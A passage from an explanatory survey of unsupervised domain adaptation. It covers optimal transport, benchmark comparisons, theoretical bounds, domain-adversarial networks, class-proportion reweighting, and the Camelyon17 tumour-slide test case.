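*Optimal Transport for Domain Adaptation* (Courty, Flamary and colleagues, 2015) studies this method and two variants. Entropic transport adds $\lambda\sum\gamma_{ij}\log\gamma_{ij}$ to the objective, which spreads the mass over more target points and makes the problem much faster to solve. If $\lambda$ is very large, every source point is mapped to the centre of the target. Class-regularised transport also penalises plans in which source points from different classes send mass to the same target point.

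They proved that exact transport recovers the change if the target points are the source points moved by a linear map with a positive definite matrix. *Geometric Domain Adaptation via Optimal Transport for Linear Regression in R^2* (2026) proves a similar result in two dimensions and combines transport with clustering to adapt a regression.

A rotation violates the condition. Courty and colleagues trained classifiers on two interlocking crescents, one per class, and rotated the target. Exact transport reduced the error rate from 10% to 3% at 20 degrees and from 40% to 21% at 50 degrees. At 90 degrees the error after transport was 51%, no better than guessing. Transport does worse at large angles because it chooses the mapping that moves the points least overall, and that mapping is no longer the rotation.

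Transport also requires similar class proportions. Suppose the source has 50 healthy and 50 ill patients, and the target has 80 healthy and 20 ill. Transport matches source and target patients one to one, so at least 30 ill source patients must be matched to healthy target patients. The classifier then learns the wrong label for at least 30 of the 80 healthy target patients. Courty and colleagues report that small differences in proportions do little harm in practice.

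Subspace methods keep only a few combinations of the inputs. If photographs from two cameras differ only in brightness, for example, one can drop brightness and train on the rest. Subspace alignment finds the main directions in which each dataset varies and lines up the source's with the target's. Sun and colleagues point out that, unlike CORAL, it doesn't match how much the data vary along those directions. Transfer component analysis looks for features in which the two distributions are close, while preserving as much variation as possible.

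### How the comparison worked

Of the 20 methods, seven use weighting, six use mapping, four use subspaces and three use other approaches. For each source and target, Lalou and colleagues randomly split the data five times, using 80% for training and 20% for testing. They split each training part five more times to choose the method's settings, so the test examples did not influence that choice. They also picked an ordinary classifier for each dataset by its accuracy on the source, and used it with nearly all the methods.

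The researchers chose settings using several label-free scores, described below, instead of target accuracy. However, they did use target labels to decide which score to use for each method, reporting results with the one that gave the highest average target accuracy on the real datasets. The results are therefore probably a little better than someone with no target labels could expect.

### Four simulated shifts

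The simulated data had two inputs and two classes. Under what Lalou and colleagues call conditional shift, the inputs in each class move, which changes the relation between inputs and classes, but a suitable map can undo the change. Under subspace shift, the target is a mirror image of the source, but the classes can still be told apart along the diagonal. The table gives accuracies on the target.

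| Method | Covariate shift | Label shift | Conditional shift | Subspace shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.19 |
| Target-trained | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| KLIEP weights | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.19 |
| Classifier weights | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| CORAL | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| Linear transport | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| Exact transport | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.02 |
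| Entropic transport | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.12 |
| Transfer component analysis | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.62 |

Under conditional shift, entropic transport recovered the whole gap and linear transport recovered 63%. Under label shift, entropic transport reduced accuracy from 0.85 to 0.60 because it had to match classes of different sizes. Mapping also did harm under covariate shift, where it moved points that were already in the right place.

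Weighting was much safer. The seven weighting methods scored between 0.83 and 0.86 under label shift and between 0.85 and 0.89 under covariate shift, so they changed accuracy little in either direction. The classifier was a support vector machine with a curved boundary, which is flexible enough to need little correction. With logistic regression, which has a straight boundary, the source-only accuracy under covariate shift was 0.80 and the target-trained accuracy was 0.91. Weights from Gaussian density estimates raised accuracy to 0.89, recovering 82% of the gap. This agrees with Shimodaira's result that weights help a misspecified model, but the weights had to be good, since KLIEP weights left accuracy at 0.80 and weights estimated with a classifier lowered it to 0.55.

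The transport methods failed on the mirror image because a reflection, like a rotation, isn't positive definite. With two classes, an accuracy of 0.02 means that exact transport paired nearly every source point with a target point of the other class, the reversal described in the first section.

### Eight real datasets

The real data included photographs of office objects, handwritten digits from two collections, newsgroup posts on different topics and Amazon reviews of different kinds of products. They also included mushrooms with two stalk shapes, two groups of possible phishing pages, and brain signals recorded from the same people in two sessions. Most of the image and text inputs were features from pretrained networks. The table gives accuracies, with the share of the gap recovered in brackets.

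| Dataset | Source-only | Target-trained | KLIEP weights | Linear transport | Entropic transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office objects, 31 classes | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.65 (0%) | 0.66 (4%) | 0.64 (−4%) |
| Office objects, 65 classes | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.56 (0%) | 0.57 (4%) | 0.58 (8%) |
| Digits | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 (0%) | 0.64 (24%) | 0.60 (14%) |
| Newsgroups | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.60 (2%) | 0.82 (56%) | 0.83 (59%) |
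| Amazon reviews | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.69 (−33%) | 0.70 (0%) | 0.62 (−267%) |
| Mushrooms | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.72 (0%) | 0.76 (14%) | 0.75 (11%) |
| Phishing | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.91 (0%) | 0.91 (0%) | 0.86 (−83%) |
| Brain signals | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.55 (0%) | 0.61 (67%) | 0.54 (−11%) |

Most weighting methods scored close to the source-only model. Lalou and colleagues suspect that the source and target data overlap too little, especially for images. When overlap is lacking, tuning often selects settings that make the weights nearly equal. The Gaussian density estimates that had worked well with two inputs failed with 50. On the digits, their accuracy was 0.11, about the same as guessing among ten classes.

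Linear transport and CORAL had the best average ranks of the 20 methods, at 4.1 and 5.1, while the source-only model averaged 10.7. Linear transport never did worse than the source-only model on these eight averages. More flexible methods sometimes did better, but they were riskier. Class-regularised transport reached 0.97 on the newsgroups, closing 93% of the gap, but scored 0.52 on the brain signals, below the source-only model.

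The Amazon reviews illustrate the danger from changed class proportions. The proportions of ratings differ between products, and entropic transport lowered accuracy by eight points. The figure of −267% makes this loss look worse than it is, because the gap between the source-only and target-trained models was only three points. In nine of the twelve pairs of product types, the gap was at most three points, so there was little to correct.

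Mapping barely helped on the office photographs. Lalou and colleagues suggest that the large number of classes is the reason. The smaller of the two collections averages about 470 photographs per domain, or 15 per class, so a slightly wrong map can easily put an object among those of another class.

The comparison also included seven methods that retrain a neural network to produce similar features in source and target. They did better on images, but on the brain signals, where data are scarce, none exceeded 0.54, compared with 0.61 for linear transport. Their advantage on images may also depend on the starting network. *UDA-Bench*, by Kalluri, Ravichandran and Chandraker, found that the benefits of such methods shrink with more advanced networks.

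### Choosing settings without target labels

Most of these methods have settings to choose, such as $\lambda$ in entropic transport. To see how much the choice matters, Lalou and colleagues repeated the comparison with settings chosen by target accuracy, which nobody could do in practice. The next table gives the average gain over the source-only model in percentage points, weighting the eight real datasets equally. Target-trained models gained 22.1 points.

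| Method | Settings chosen without target labels | Settings chosen with target labels |
|---|---|---|
| KLIEP weights | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| CORAL | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Linear transport | 5.6 | 7.4 |
| Subspace alignment | 3.9 | 7.4 |
| Entropic transport | 2.5 | 5.3 |

Better tuning would hardly have helped the KLIEP weights. Subspace alignment could match linear transport, but it loses almost half of its gain because nobody can tell which settings are good. CORAL loses little because the researchers tried only two settings for it. The number of settings doesn't explain all the differences, however. They tried ten combinations for linear transport and nine for entropic transport, so entropic transport seems more sensitive to the choice.

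The simulated data contain more extreme cases. Transfer subspace learning had an accuracy of 0.20 under subspace shift, the kind it was designed for, when its settings were chosen without target labels, and 0.86 when they were chosen by target accuracy. A weighting method designed for label shift went from 0.86 to 0.93 with the same change, matching the target-trained model. Transfer component analysis, however, scored at most 0.04 on the office photographs with both ways of choosing settings, so either none of the settings tried was suitable or the method doesn't work on such data.

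This makes many published results hard to interpret. Lalou and colleagues looked up the original papers on their 20 methods and found that several described no procedure for choosing settings, and that the one on transfer component analysis had used labelled target examples. *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* calls choosing settings by the target's test labels a bad practice that has made progress look better than it is. *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025) still compares its method with competitors that all report their best accuracy according to the target labels.

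There are several ways to score a model without target labels:

- *Importance weighting* is the weighted cross-validation described in the supernova section.
- *Deep embedded validation* computes the weights from the model's features instead of the original inputs. You, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, a paper first published in 2019, also add a correction that reduces the noise.
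- *Prediction entropy* favours models that are confident about the target examples. *Soft neighbourhood density* applies a similar idea to the similarities between predictions.
- *MixVal* blends pairs of target examples and checks whether the predictions for the blends fit those for the originals.
- *Circular validation* adapts the model to the target and predicts the target's labels. It then treats these predictions as true labels, adapts back to the source, and measures how many of the original source labels it recovers.

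The benchmark compared each score with the true accuracy on the target.

| Score | Correlation with target accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on labelled target examples | 0.98 |
| Circular validation | 0.71 |
| Importance weighting | 0.56 |
| MixVal | 0.34 |
| Entropy, neighbourhood density, deep embedded validation | 0.06 or less |

Entropy probably does badly because a model can be confidently wrong. If a map moves all the source examples of one class far from the target, the classifier may assign every target example to the other class with high confidence and get an excellent entropy score.

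Circular validation can also give a perfect score to a map that mislabels every target example in two classes. This happens if the map swaps the classes on the way to the target and swaps them again on the way back, so that every source label returns correctly. Validation by importance weighting requires the source and target inputs to overlap and the relation between inputs and labels to stay the same, and these conditions often fail when people turn to mapping.

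Even the better scores are imprecise. When circular validation or importance weighting gave a value close to 1, the true accuracy was anywhere between 0.5 and 1. The correlations may also overstate how well the scores work, because they pool results from different datasets. A score that is high on easy datasets and low on hard ones would correlate with accuracy even if it could not pick the best settings for any one dataset. Still, circular validation was the best score for 10 of the 20 methods. When the researchers compared the scores on each shift, circular validation and importance weighting had the best average ranks.

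These findings may not carry over to deep networks. The researchers didn't try circular validation on deep methods because it requires training each network twice. MixVal was the best score for four of the seven deep methods. Deep networks also require choosing when to stop training. *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging* (2026) treats the choice of algorithm, settings and stopping point as a single problem, and lists nine scores that use only target data.

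A few target labels would make the choice much easier. With 100 randomly chosen labelled examples, the standard error of an estimated accuracy is at most 5 points, which is small enough to detect a failure like that of entropic transport under label shift. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) aims to use fewer labels by starting from a label-free estimate of each model's accuracy and then choosing which target examples to label.

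## Handwritten digits and features made alike across domains

The mapping methods in the last section moved points in an input space chosen beforehand. A neural network can instead learn features that look alike in source and target, as the first section described. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) proved the theorem usually cited in favour of this idea.

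### A bound with three terms

Let $R_S(h)$ and $R_T(h)$ be the source and target error rates of a classifier $h$ from some class $H$. The theorem states that

$$R_T(h)\le R_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d(S,T)+\lambda,$$

where

$$d(S,T)=2\sup_{h,h'\in H}\big|P_S(h\ne h')-P_T(h\ne h')\big|,\qquad\lambda=\min_{h'\in H}\big[R_S(h')+R_T(h')\big].$$

The divergence $d$ compares how often two classifiers disagree in the source and in the target, for whichever pair shows the largest difference. The last term, $\lambda$, is the sum of the source and target errors of the best single classifier for both, $h^*$. (Estimating $d$ from samples adds another term, which shrinks as the number of unlabelled examples grows.)

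The proof starts from the fact that, on the target, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most $\tfrac12d$ higher on the target than on the source. On the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so that rate is at most $R_S(h)+R_S(h^*)$. Adding these up gives the bound.

In the earlier example, 5% of the young and 20% of the old have an illness, and the source is 80% young while the target is half young and half old. Suppose a classifier sees only age. The best one predicts "healthy" for everybody, so its error is 8% on the source and 12.5% on the target, and $\lambda$ is 20.5%. Two classifiers can disagree on exactly the old people, who make up 20% of the source and 50% of the target, so $\tfrac12d$ is 30%. The bound for this classifier is $8+30+20.5=58.5\%$, far above the true target error of 12.5%. The bound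 is therefore more useful for showing which factors matter than for estimating the error.

Nobody has to search through pairs of classifiers to estimate the divergence. One can pool equal numbers of source and target examples and train a classifier to tell them apart. If its error rate is $\epsilon$, the divergence is approximately

$$2(1-2\epsilon).$$

In the example, the best such classifier assigns the young to the source and the old to the target. It misclassifies 20% of the source and 50% of the target, so $\epsilon=0.35$ and the formula gives 0.6, as before. If the classifier can do no better than guessing, the estimate is zero. The first section used this domain classifier to obtain propensity scores, but the methods below look for features that make it fail.

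The formula is exact only for the best domain classifier in a suitable class, and that classifier is usually too hard to find. A badly trained classifier makes more errors, so the formula underestimates the divergence.

The third term, $\lambda$, is the main difficulty because it depends on the target error and so can't be measured without target labels. The source error requires only source labels, and the divergence requires none. Bouvier, Very and colleagues (2020) call $\lambda$ intractable for this reason in *Robust Domain Adaptation*. The theorem doesn't assume covariate shift, but it guarantees little unless some classifier does well on both distributions.

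### The domain-adversarial network

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, turned the first two terms of the bound into a training procedure. Their domain-adversarial neural network, or DANN, has three parts. A feature extractor $\phi$ turns an input $x$ into features $z=\phi(x)$. A label classifier predicts the output from $z$, and a domain classifier estimates from $z$ whether the example comes from the source or the target. Each training step uses some labelled source examples and some unlabelled target examples:

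1. The feature extractor computes the features of all the examples.
2. The label classifier predicts the outputs of the source examples, which gives the label loss $L_y$. The domain classifier predicts the origin of every example, which gives the domain loss $L_d$.
3. The optimiser changes each classifier's parameters to lower that classifier's own loss.
4. It changes the feature extractor's parameters to lower $L_y-\alpha L_d$, where the constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the alignment.

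The minus sign in the last step sets the features against the domain classifier, hence the name "adversarial".

Ordinary training software minimises losses, so Ganin and colleagues placed a gradient reversal layer between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. The layer passes the features on unchanged but multiplies the gradient by $-\alpha$ during backpropagation, where $\alpha$ is positive. Suppose that increasing one parameter of the feature extractor raises the label loss at a rate of 0.3 and the domain loss at a rate of 0.5. Without the reversal, the optimiser would lower the parameter in proportion to $0.3+0.5$. With the reversal and $\alpha=1$, the combined gradient is $0.3-0.5=-0.2$, so the optimiser raises the parameter, which makes the label loss slightly worse but aligns the features better.

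Ganin and colleagues first tried a small version of DANN on two interlocking crescents, the shape that caused problems for optimal transport in the last section. The source had 150 points in each crescent, and the target was the same shape rotated by 35 degrees. An ordinary network misclassified some target points, while DANN classified all the source and target points correctly.

The main alternative to a domain classifier is a penalty on the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

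$$\mathrm{MMD}=\big\|\mathbb{E}_S[K(\cdot,\phi(x))]-\mathbb{E}_T[K(\cdot,\phi(x))]\big\|.$$

Kernel mean matching reduced this distance by weighting the source supernovae. Here the examples keep equal weights and training changes the features. If $K$ is the product of two numbers, the MMD is the difference between the averages, which was 60 for the blood readings that averaged 50 in one laboratory and 110 in the other. With a Gaussian kernel, the MMD also depends on differences in spread and shape. The MMD has the advantage that it can be calculated directly from the examples, without training an opposing network.

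### Plain digits and digits on photographs

The standard demonstration of DANN uses handwritten digits. The source is MNIST, with 60,000 greyscale training images. *Direct domain adaptation through reciprocal linear transformations* (2021) describes the target, MNIST-M, as MNIST digits combined with random patches of colour photographs. A network trained on digits with a plain background often struggles to recognise these, although people do so easily.

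Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, give rounded figures from papers of 2015 and 2016.

| Training data | Accuracy on MNIST-M |
|---|---|
| Labelled MNIST only | over 55% |
| Labelled MNIST and unlabelled MNIST-M | over 80% |
| Labelled MNIST-M | over 95% |

If the figures are right, adaptation recovered roughly 60% of the gap. Weighting could not have achieved anything similar, because a full-colour image has probability zero in MNIST, so the domains do not overlap. The results are now mainly of historical interest, but they made the method popular.

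The test also suits the method unusually well. The shape of a digit determines its label in both datasets, so features that describe the shape and ignore the background satisfy every requirement. Each digit should also be about as common in one dataset as in the other, because MNIST-M consists of MNIST digits. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) note in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* that Ganin and colleagues' method failed on a less convenient pair, from MNIST to photographs of house numbers.

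### Perfect alignment and total error

DANN reduces the first two terms of the bound but not the third. Zhao and colleagues constructed an example with one input variable to show what can go wrong. The source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0 and are positive if $x>-\tfrac12$. The target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2 and are positive if $x<\tfrac32$. The rule "positive between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac32$" classifies every input in both domains correctly, so $\lambda=0$.

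Now let the features be

$$\phi(x)=\begin{cases}x+1&\text{in the source}\\x-1&\text{in the target.}\end{cases}$$

The source and target features are both spread evenly between 0 and 1, so they are perfectly aligned. But source examples are positive when $z > \tfrac12$, and target examples are positive when $z < \tfrac12$. Any prediction for a given $z$ is right in one distribution and wrong in the other, so a classifier's two error rates always add up to 100%, and a classifier with no source error is wrong about every target example.

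The bound still holds because these features have raised $\lambda$ from 0 to 1, but detecting this increase requires target labels. If the target features were $2-x$ instead of $x-1$, the alignment would still be perfect, and the source and target errors would both be zero. The two solutions have the same training objective value and differ only by a reversal of the target, like the one described in the first section for symmetric blood readings.

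Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Limits of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Data Poisoning*, prove that this kind of failure is unavoidable when the relation between features and labels differs between the domains. The target error is at least that difference minus both the source error and the distance between the two feature distributions. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the difference is 1 and the other two terms are 0, so the target error must be 100%. Reducing the source error and the distance raises this lower bound unless the difference also falls.

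### Unequal class proportions

Alignment also causes errors when the classes occur in different proportions. Suppose that 50% of the source and 90% of the target are positive. If the features have the same distribution in both, any classifier calls the same share $q$ of examples positive in both. To turn a share of 50% into $q$, it must be wrong on at least $|q-0.5|$ of the source, and likewise on at least $|q-0.9|$ of the target. Therefore

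$$R_S+R_T\ge|q-0.5|+|q-0.9|\ge0.4.$$

The source and target errors add up to at least 40 percentage points. If the source error is zero, then $q=0.5$ and the target error is at least 40%, however much data there is. A classifier on the original inputs might have made no errors. If the classes look the same in source and target and are easy to tell apart, a change in their proportions does no harm unless the features are aligned.

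Imperfect alignment loosens the constraint. If the probability of any set of feature values differs by at most 10 points between source and target, the two shares of positive predictions can also differ by up to 10 points, and the errors must add up to at least 30 points. The forced error disappears only if the probability of some set of feature values differs by at least 40 points.

Zhao and colleagues proved a general version of this trade-off. It measures differences by the Jensen–Shannon distance $d_{JS}$, which compares each distribution with the average of the two:

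$$R_S+R_T\ge\tfrac12\big(d_{JS}(\text{labels})-d_{JS}(\text{features})\big)^2,$$

provided that the labels differ at least as much as the features. For shares of 50% and 90% and aligned features, it gives only about 7 points instead of 40. The authors say that their bound isn't necessarily the tightest, and in their own example, where the proportions are equal, it gives zero even though the errors add up to 100%.

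Zhao and colleagues also trained DANN on pairs from three collections of digits. Accuracy on the target rose quickly, peaked within about ten iterations and then slowly fell, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. They attribute the fall to differences in class proportions, but the classes in these collections are fairly balanced, so some of the fall may come from classes that moved to the wrong place, as in the example with one input.

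Johansson and colleagues changed the proportions deliberately, using ordinary MNIST as the source and removing more and more digits from the target. When the target is also MNIST, a model trained only on the source should do well, because every kind of target image occurs in the source. DANN did steadily worse as more digits were removed. If three of ten equally common digits are missing, aligning the features puts 30% of the target images among source images of those three digits, and a classifier with no source error then mislabels all of those target images. With MNIST-M as the target, DANN helped when few digits were missing, but eventually did no better than the source-only model.

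Johansson and colleagues then kept DANN's features and trained a new classifier on them with target labels. It performed nearly as well as a network trained entirely on target data. The features therefore still contained the information needed to recognise the digits, but their relation to the digits was no longer the same in source and target.

### Missing overlap and lost information

Equal proportions don't remove the problem if source and target fail to overlap. Suppose that half the source photographs show cats indoors and half show dogs outdoors, while half the target photographs show cats outdoors and half show dogs indoors. A feature that describes the animal and one that describes the place each have the same distribution in source and target, and each predicts the source labels perfectly. On the target, the animal feature still labels every photograph correctly, but the place feature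 labels every one incorrectly. This is a verbal version of Johansson and colleagues' example with two inputs.

Covariate shift holds in this case, and a perfect invariant feature exists. But we can't determine which feature to use from the labelled source photographs and unlabelled target photographs alone. We could if the source also included a few photographs of cats outdoors, which is why Johansson and colleagues regard overlap as more important than alignment.

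The MMD can even rank two problems in the wrong order. In another of their examples, the source covers the whole target in one problem and only part of it in the other, yet the MMD is smaller in the second problem.

Johansson and colleagues therefore proposed a bound that measures missing overlap instead of the distance between the distributions. It assumes covariate shift in the original inputs:

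$$R_T\le\mathbb{E}_S\big[w(z)\,\ell\big]+M\,d_{\text{supp}}+\eta.$$

The loss $\ell$ never exceeds $M$. The weight $w(z)$ is the usual importance weight where the source density is above some small threshold, and 1 in the remaining, poorly covered region. The term $d_{\text{supp}}$ is the target probability of that region minus its source probability, and $\eta$ is the additional target error from information lost in the features.

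Two earlier examples show what the terms do. When the source contains no old people, the first term is 2.5% and the second is the full 50%, which gives the upper limit of 52.5% from the first section. In the illness example, dropping age from the features aligns them perfectly, so all weights are 1 and $d_{\text{supp}}$ is zero. If the classifier predicts "healthy" for everybody, $\eta$ is the whole 4.5-point difference between its source and target errors.

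Calculating $\eta$, like $\lambda$, requires target labels. $\eta$ is zero if the inputs can be reconstructed from the features, but such features can't improve the overlap. As a compromise, Johansson and colleagues suggest also training the network to reconstruct the inputs approximately. Bouvier and colleagues describe the same conflict in terms of the older bound. Discarding information never increases the divergence or decreases $\lambda$, so alignment helps only if the reduction in divergence outweighs the increase in $\lambda$, which can't be measured without target labels.

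### The impossibility theorems

A better algorithm can't avoid these problems. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) covers every algorithm that is given labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples. It examines three assumptions: covariate shift, a small divergence and a small $\lambda$.

Covariate shift and a small divergence aren't enough for adaptation to succeed. Suppose the source inputs are the odd thousandths between 0 and 1 (0.001, 0.003 and so on), the target inputs are the even ones, and every source example has label 0. The classifiers in $H$ compare the input with a threshold, so two of them disagree on an interval. Any interval contains almost the same share of source and target, so the divergence is tiny. The target labels could all be 0 or all be 1, and covariate shift holds in both cases because no number occurs in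 both distributions. The algorithm gets the same data either way, so its error rates in the two cases add up to 100%, and at least one is 50% or more regardless of the sample size.

Covariate shift and a small $\lambda$ aren't enough either. In the counterexample, the target lies in a region that contains only a small fraction of the source. Some classifier can do well on both domains, since errors on that fraction hardly affect its source error, but the source labels aren't enough to identify it. By the original bound, a small divergence and a small $\lambda$ are enough together, without assuming covariate shift.

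The paper also compares weighting with plain training. Suppose the source is spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere, and the target lies entirely above 0.9. The classifiers predict 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. Plain training sets the threshold at 0.7, which misclassifies only 10% of the source but predicts 0 for the whole target. Weighting gives no weight to anything below 0.9, so it moves the threshold to 1 and predicts 1 for the whole target. With the same training data, weighting reduces the target error from 100% to zero if covariate shift holds, but raises it from zero to 100% if the relation between inputs and labels has changed and all target labels are 0.

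These are worst cases. Labels rarely alternate between neighbouring inputs, and a digit with a slightly thicker line is still the same digit. But success then depends on assumptions of that kind, which need to be stated. When source and target do share their inputs, weighting can succeed in principle, but it may need a great deal of data. Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong assumptions, the required number of examples grows without limit with the number of possible inputs. In some settings, most of these examples can be unlabelled target data, which is usually easy to collect.

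### Aligning within classes

One response to the problem of wrongly matched classes is to compare source and target separately for each class. The target has no labels, so the conditional domain-adversarial network, or CDAN, uses the model's predictions. If the label classifier gives a digit the probabilities $p_0,\dots,p_9$, the domain classifier receives

$$(p_0z,\;p_1z,\;\dots,\;p_9z)$$

instead of $z$ alone. For an image that the model confidently recognises as a 3, only the part $p_3z$ is far from zero. The domain classifier can therefore compare the source's 3s with what the model believes to be the target's 3s.

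This assumes that most of those predictions are right. In the example with one input, the classifier labels every positive target example negative and every negative one positive, yet the features match perfectly within each predicted class. CDAN can also fail when class proportions differ between the domains. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) extended Zhao and colleagues' lower bound to CDAN. Matching predictions and features together also matches the shares of the predicted classes, so if 50% of examples are positive in one domain and 90% in the other, the two domains' error rates still add up to at least 40 percentage points.

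Other responses relax the alignment. Wu, Winston and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*, do not require the two feature distributions to match exactly. Bouvier and colleagues weight each source example by its features, and use predicted target labels to check whether aligned features have the same labels. When they strongly changed the class proportions in the source, their method remained robust while ordinary alignment got much worse.

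### Aligning after reweighting the classes

Tachet des Combes and colleagues deal with the proportions directly. They assume what they call generalised label shift:

$$p_S(z\mid y)=p_T(z\mid y)\quad\text{for every class }y.$$

Under ordinary label shift, the inputs for each class have the same distribution in both domains, which is clearly false for grey and coloured digits. Here, only the learned features have to meet this condition. A 3 on a photograph doesn't look like a 3 on a plain background, but the features could represent both by the same outline.

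If the assumption holds, the target features have the distribution

$$p_T(z)=\sum_y w_y\,p_S(z,y),\qquad w_y=\frac{p_T(y)}{p_S(y)}.$$

The target should therefore match a reweighted source. If 50% of source examples and 90% of target examples are positive, positive source examples get weight $0.9/0.5=1.8$ and negative ones get $0.1/0.5=0.2$. The weighted source is then also 90% positive, so alignment no longer forces any errors.

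Training starts with equal weights. After each pass through the data, the method estimates new weights from the confusion matrix, as in the section on disease rates, and averages them with the old ones. The domain classifier's loss uses these weights, while the label loss gives every class equal total weight.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that under generalised label shift, the source and target errors add up to at most twice the source error on the worst class. If the model misclassifies at most 3% of the source images of each digit, the sum is at most 6%. However, matching the target to the weighted source doesn't guarantee that generalised label shift holds. One sufficient condition is that the features form separate clusters, each containing a single class, and that each class occupies the same cluster in source and target. Checking that the classes occupy the same clusters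 requires target labels. In Zhao and colleagues' example, each of the two classes makes up half of both distributions, the estimated weights are 1, and the match is perfect, but every target prediction is wrong.

The experiments adapted between MNIST and USPS, a collection of digits from American mail, in both directions. They also used VisDA, a task that adapts from synthetic to real images. In the skewed versions, the researchers kept only 30% of the source images from half of the classes. The table gives accuracies in percent, averaged over five runs.

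| Method | Digits | Skewed digits | Skewed VisDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 77.2 | 75.7 | 49.0 |
| DANN | 93.2 | 83.2 | 52.9 |
| DANN, estimated class weights | 94.9 | 92.5 | 60.2 |
| DANN, true class weights | 95.3 | 94.5 | 62.1 |
| CDAN | 95.7 | 88.2 | 60.2 |
| CDAN, estimated class weights | 95.9 | 93.2 | 65.8 |
| CDAN, true class weights | 95.9 | 94.8 | 66.9 |

With the original proportions, the weights made little difference. In the skewed data, they raised DANN's accuracy on the digits by 9.3 points, and the estimated weights gave most of the improvement that the true ones did. The comparison doesn't include a model trained on the target data, so we can't calculate what share of the gap was closed. In 100 further digit tasks with various classes thinned out, the weighted DANN was more accurate than the plain one every time, and its advantage tended to grow with the difference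 in proportions.

In the skewed digits task, keeping 30% of the images for half of the digits reduces that half from about 50% of the source to 23%. By the simple argument about shares, if the features were perfectly aligned and there were no source error, the target error would be at least 27%. DANN's error was only 17%, so its features can't have been fully aligned when it did best. But its accuracy fell after a few passes through the data, while the weighted version kept improving. The table reports the best test accuracy at any point in training. Choosing that point requires target labels, so all the figures are somewhat optimistic, and plain DANN probably benefits most.

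Almost all the gain came from weighting the domain loss. With the true proportions, weighting only that loss gave 94.4% on the skewed digits, while weighting only the label loss gave 84.5%. This fits the results on cats and dogs, where weights in the label loss had little lasting effect on a network that could fit all its training data. Weights in the domain loss change which features count as aligned, so the network can't cancel their effect by fitting the labels.

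None of these methods can reliably detect when a class in one domain has been matched to a different class in the other. Mehra and colleagues exploited this by adding mislabelled or subtly altered images to the source data to cause such mismatches. They tested six adaptation methods, including DANN, CDAN and the reweighted versions of both, on digits and office objects. With 10% poisoned data, target accuracy fell to almost zero in some cases.

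## Tumour slides from a hospital not seen in training

Tissue slides from different hospitals differ unintentionally, unlike the digit images in the last section. Laboratories stain thin slices of tissue to make the cells visible, and the colours depend on the dyes, the procedure and the scanner that photographs the slide. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) made this variation a test case in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice.

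The test case, Camelyon17, has about 450,000 small image patches from 50 lymph node slides, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. The classifier must decide whether the centre of a patch contains breast cancer that has spread. Three hospitals supply the training data, and a fourth supplies the data for choosing settings. Koh and colleagues chose the fifth as the target because its patches looked the most different.

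Earlier research identified staining as the main difference between these hospitals, but their scanners also differ. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) report in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* that three of the hospitals used the same model of scanner, while the other two each used a different one. The patients may differ too. The test has no label shift, because half of the labelled patches in each set contain tumour. Weighting is unpromising, since few source patches are likely to look like those from the most distinctive hospital.

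Koh and colleagues trained ten networks that differed only in their random start.

| Patches from | Average accuracy (%) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| The three training hospitals | 93.2 | 5.2 |
| The fourth hospital | 84.9 | 3.1 |
| The fifth hospital (target) | 70.3 | 6.4 |

The standard deviation is 6.4 points, so two networks trained the same way typically differ by about seven points at the fifth hospital. Some do well there, but nobody can reliably identify them using data from the other four hospitals.

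To check whether the fifth hospital's patches are simply harder to classify, the researchers moved one of its ten slides into the training set and tested on the other nine. Accuracy on those nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so much of the drop comes from the shift.

They also tried a neural version of CORAL, which penalises differences between the averages and covariances of the features. They used it to align the features of the three training hospitals with each other, without any target data. Accuracy rose slightly at the fourth hospital, to 86.2%, but fell to 59.5% at the fifth, so results at one new hospital can be a poor guide to results at another.

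### Three uses of unlabelled slides

Hospitals accumulate slides that no pathologist has annotated. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) added 600,030 unlabelled patches from the fifth hospital and compared three ways of using them.

Feature alignment makes source and target features similar. The researchers tested CORAL, now applied between source and target, and DANN, which trains the features to make it hard for a classifier to identify which domain they came from.

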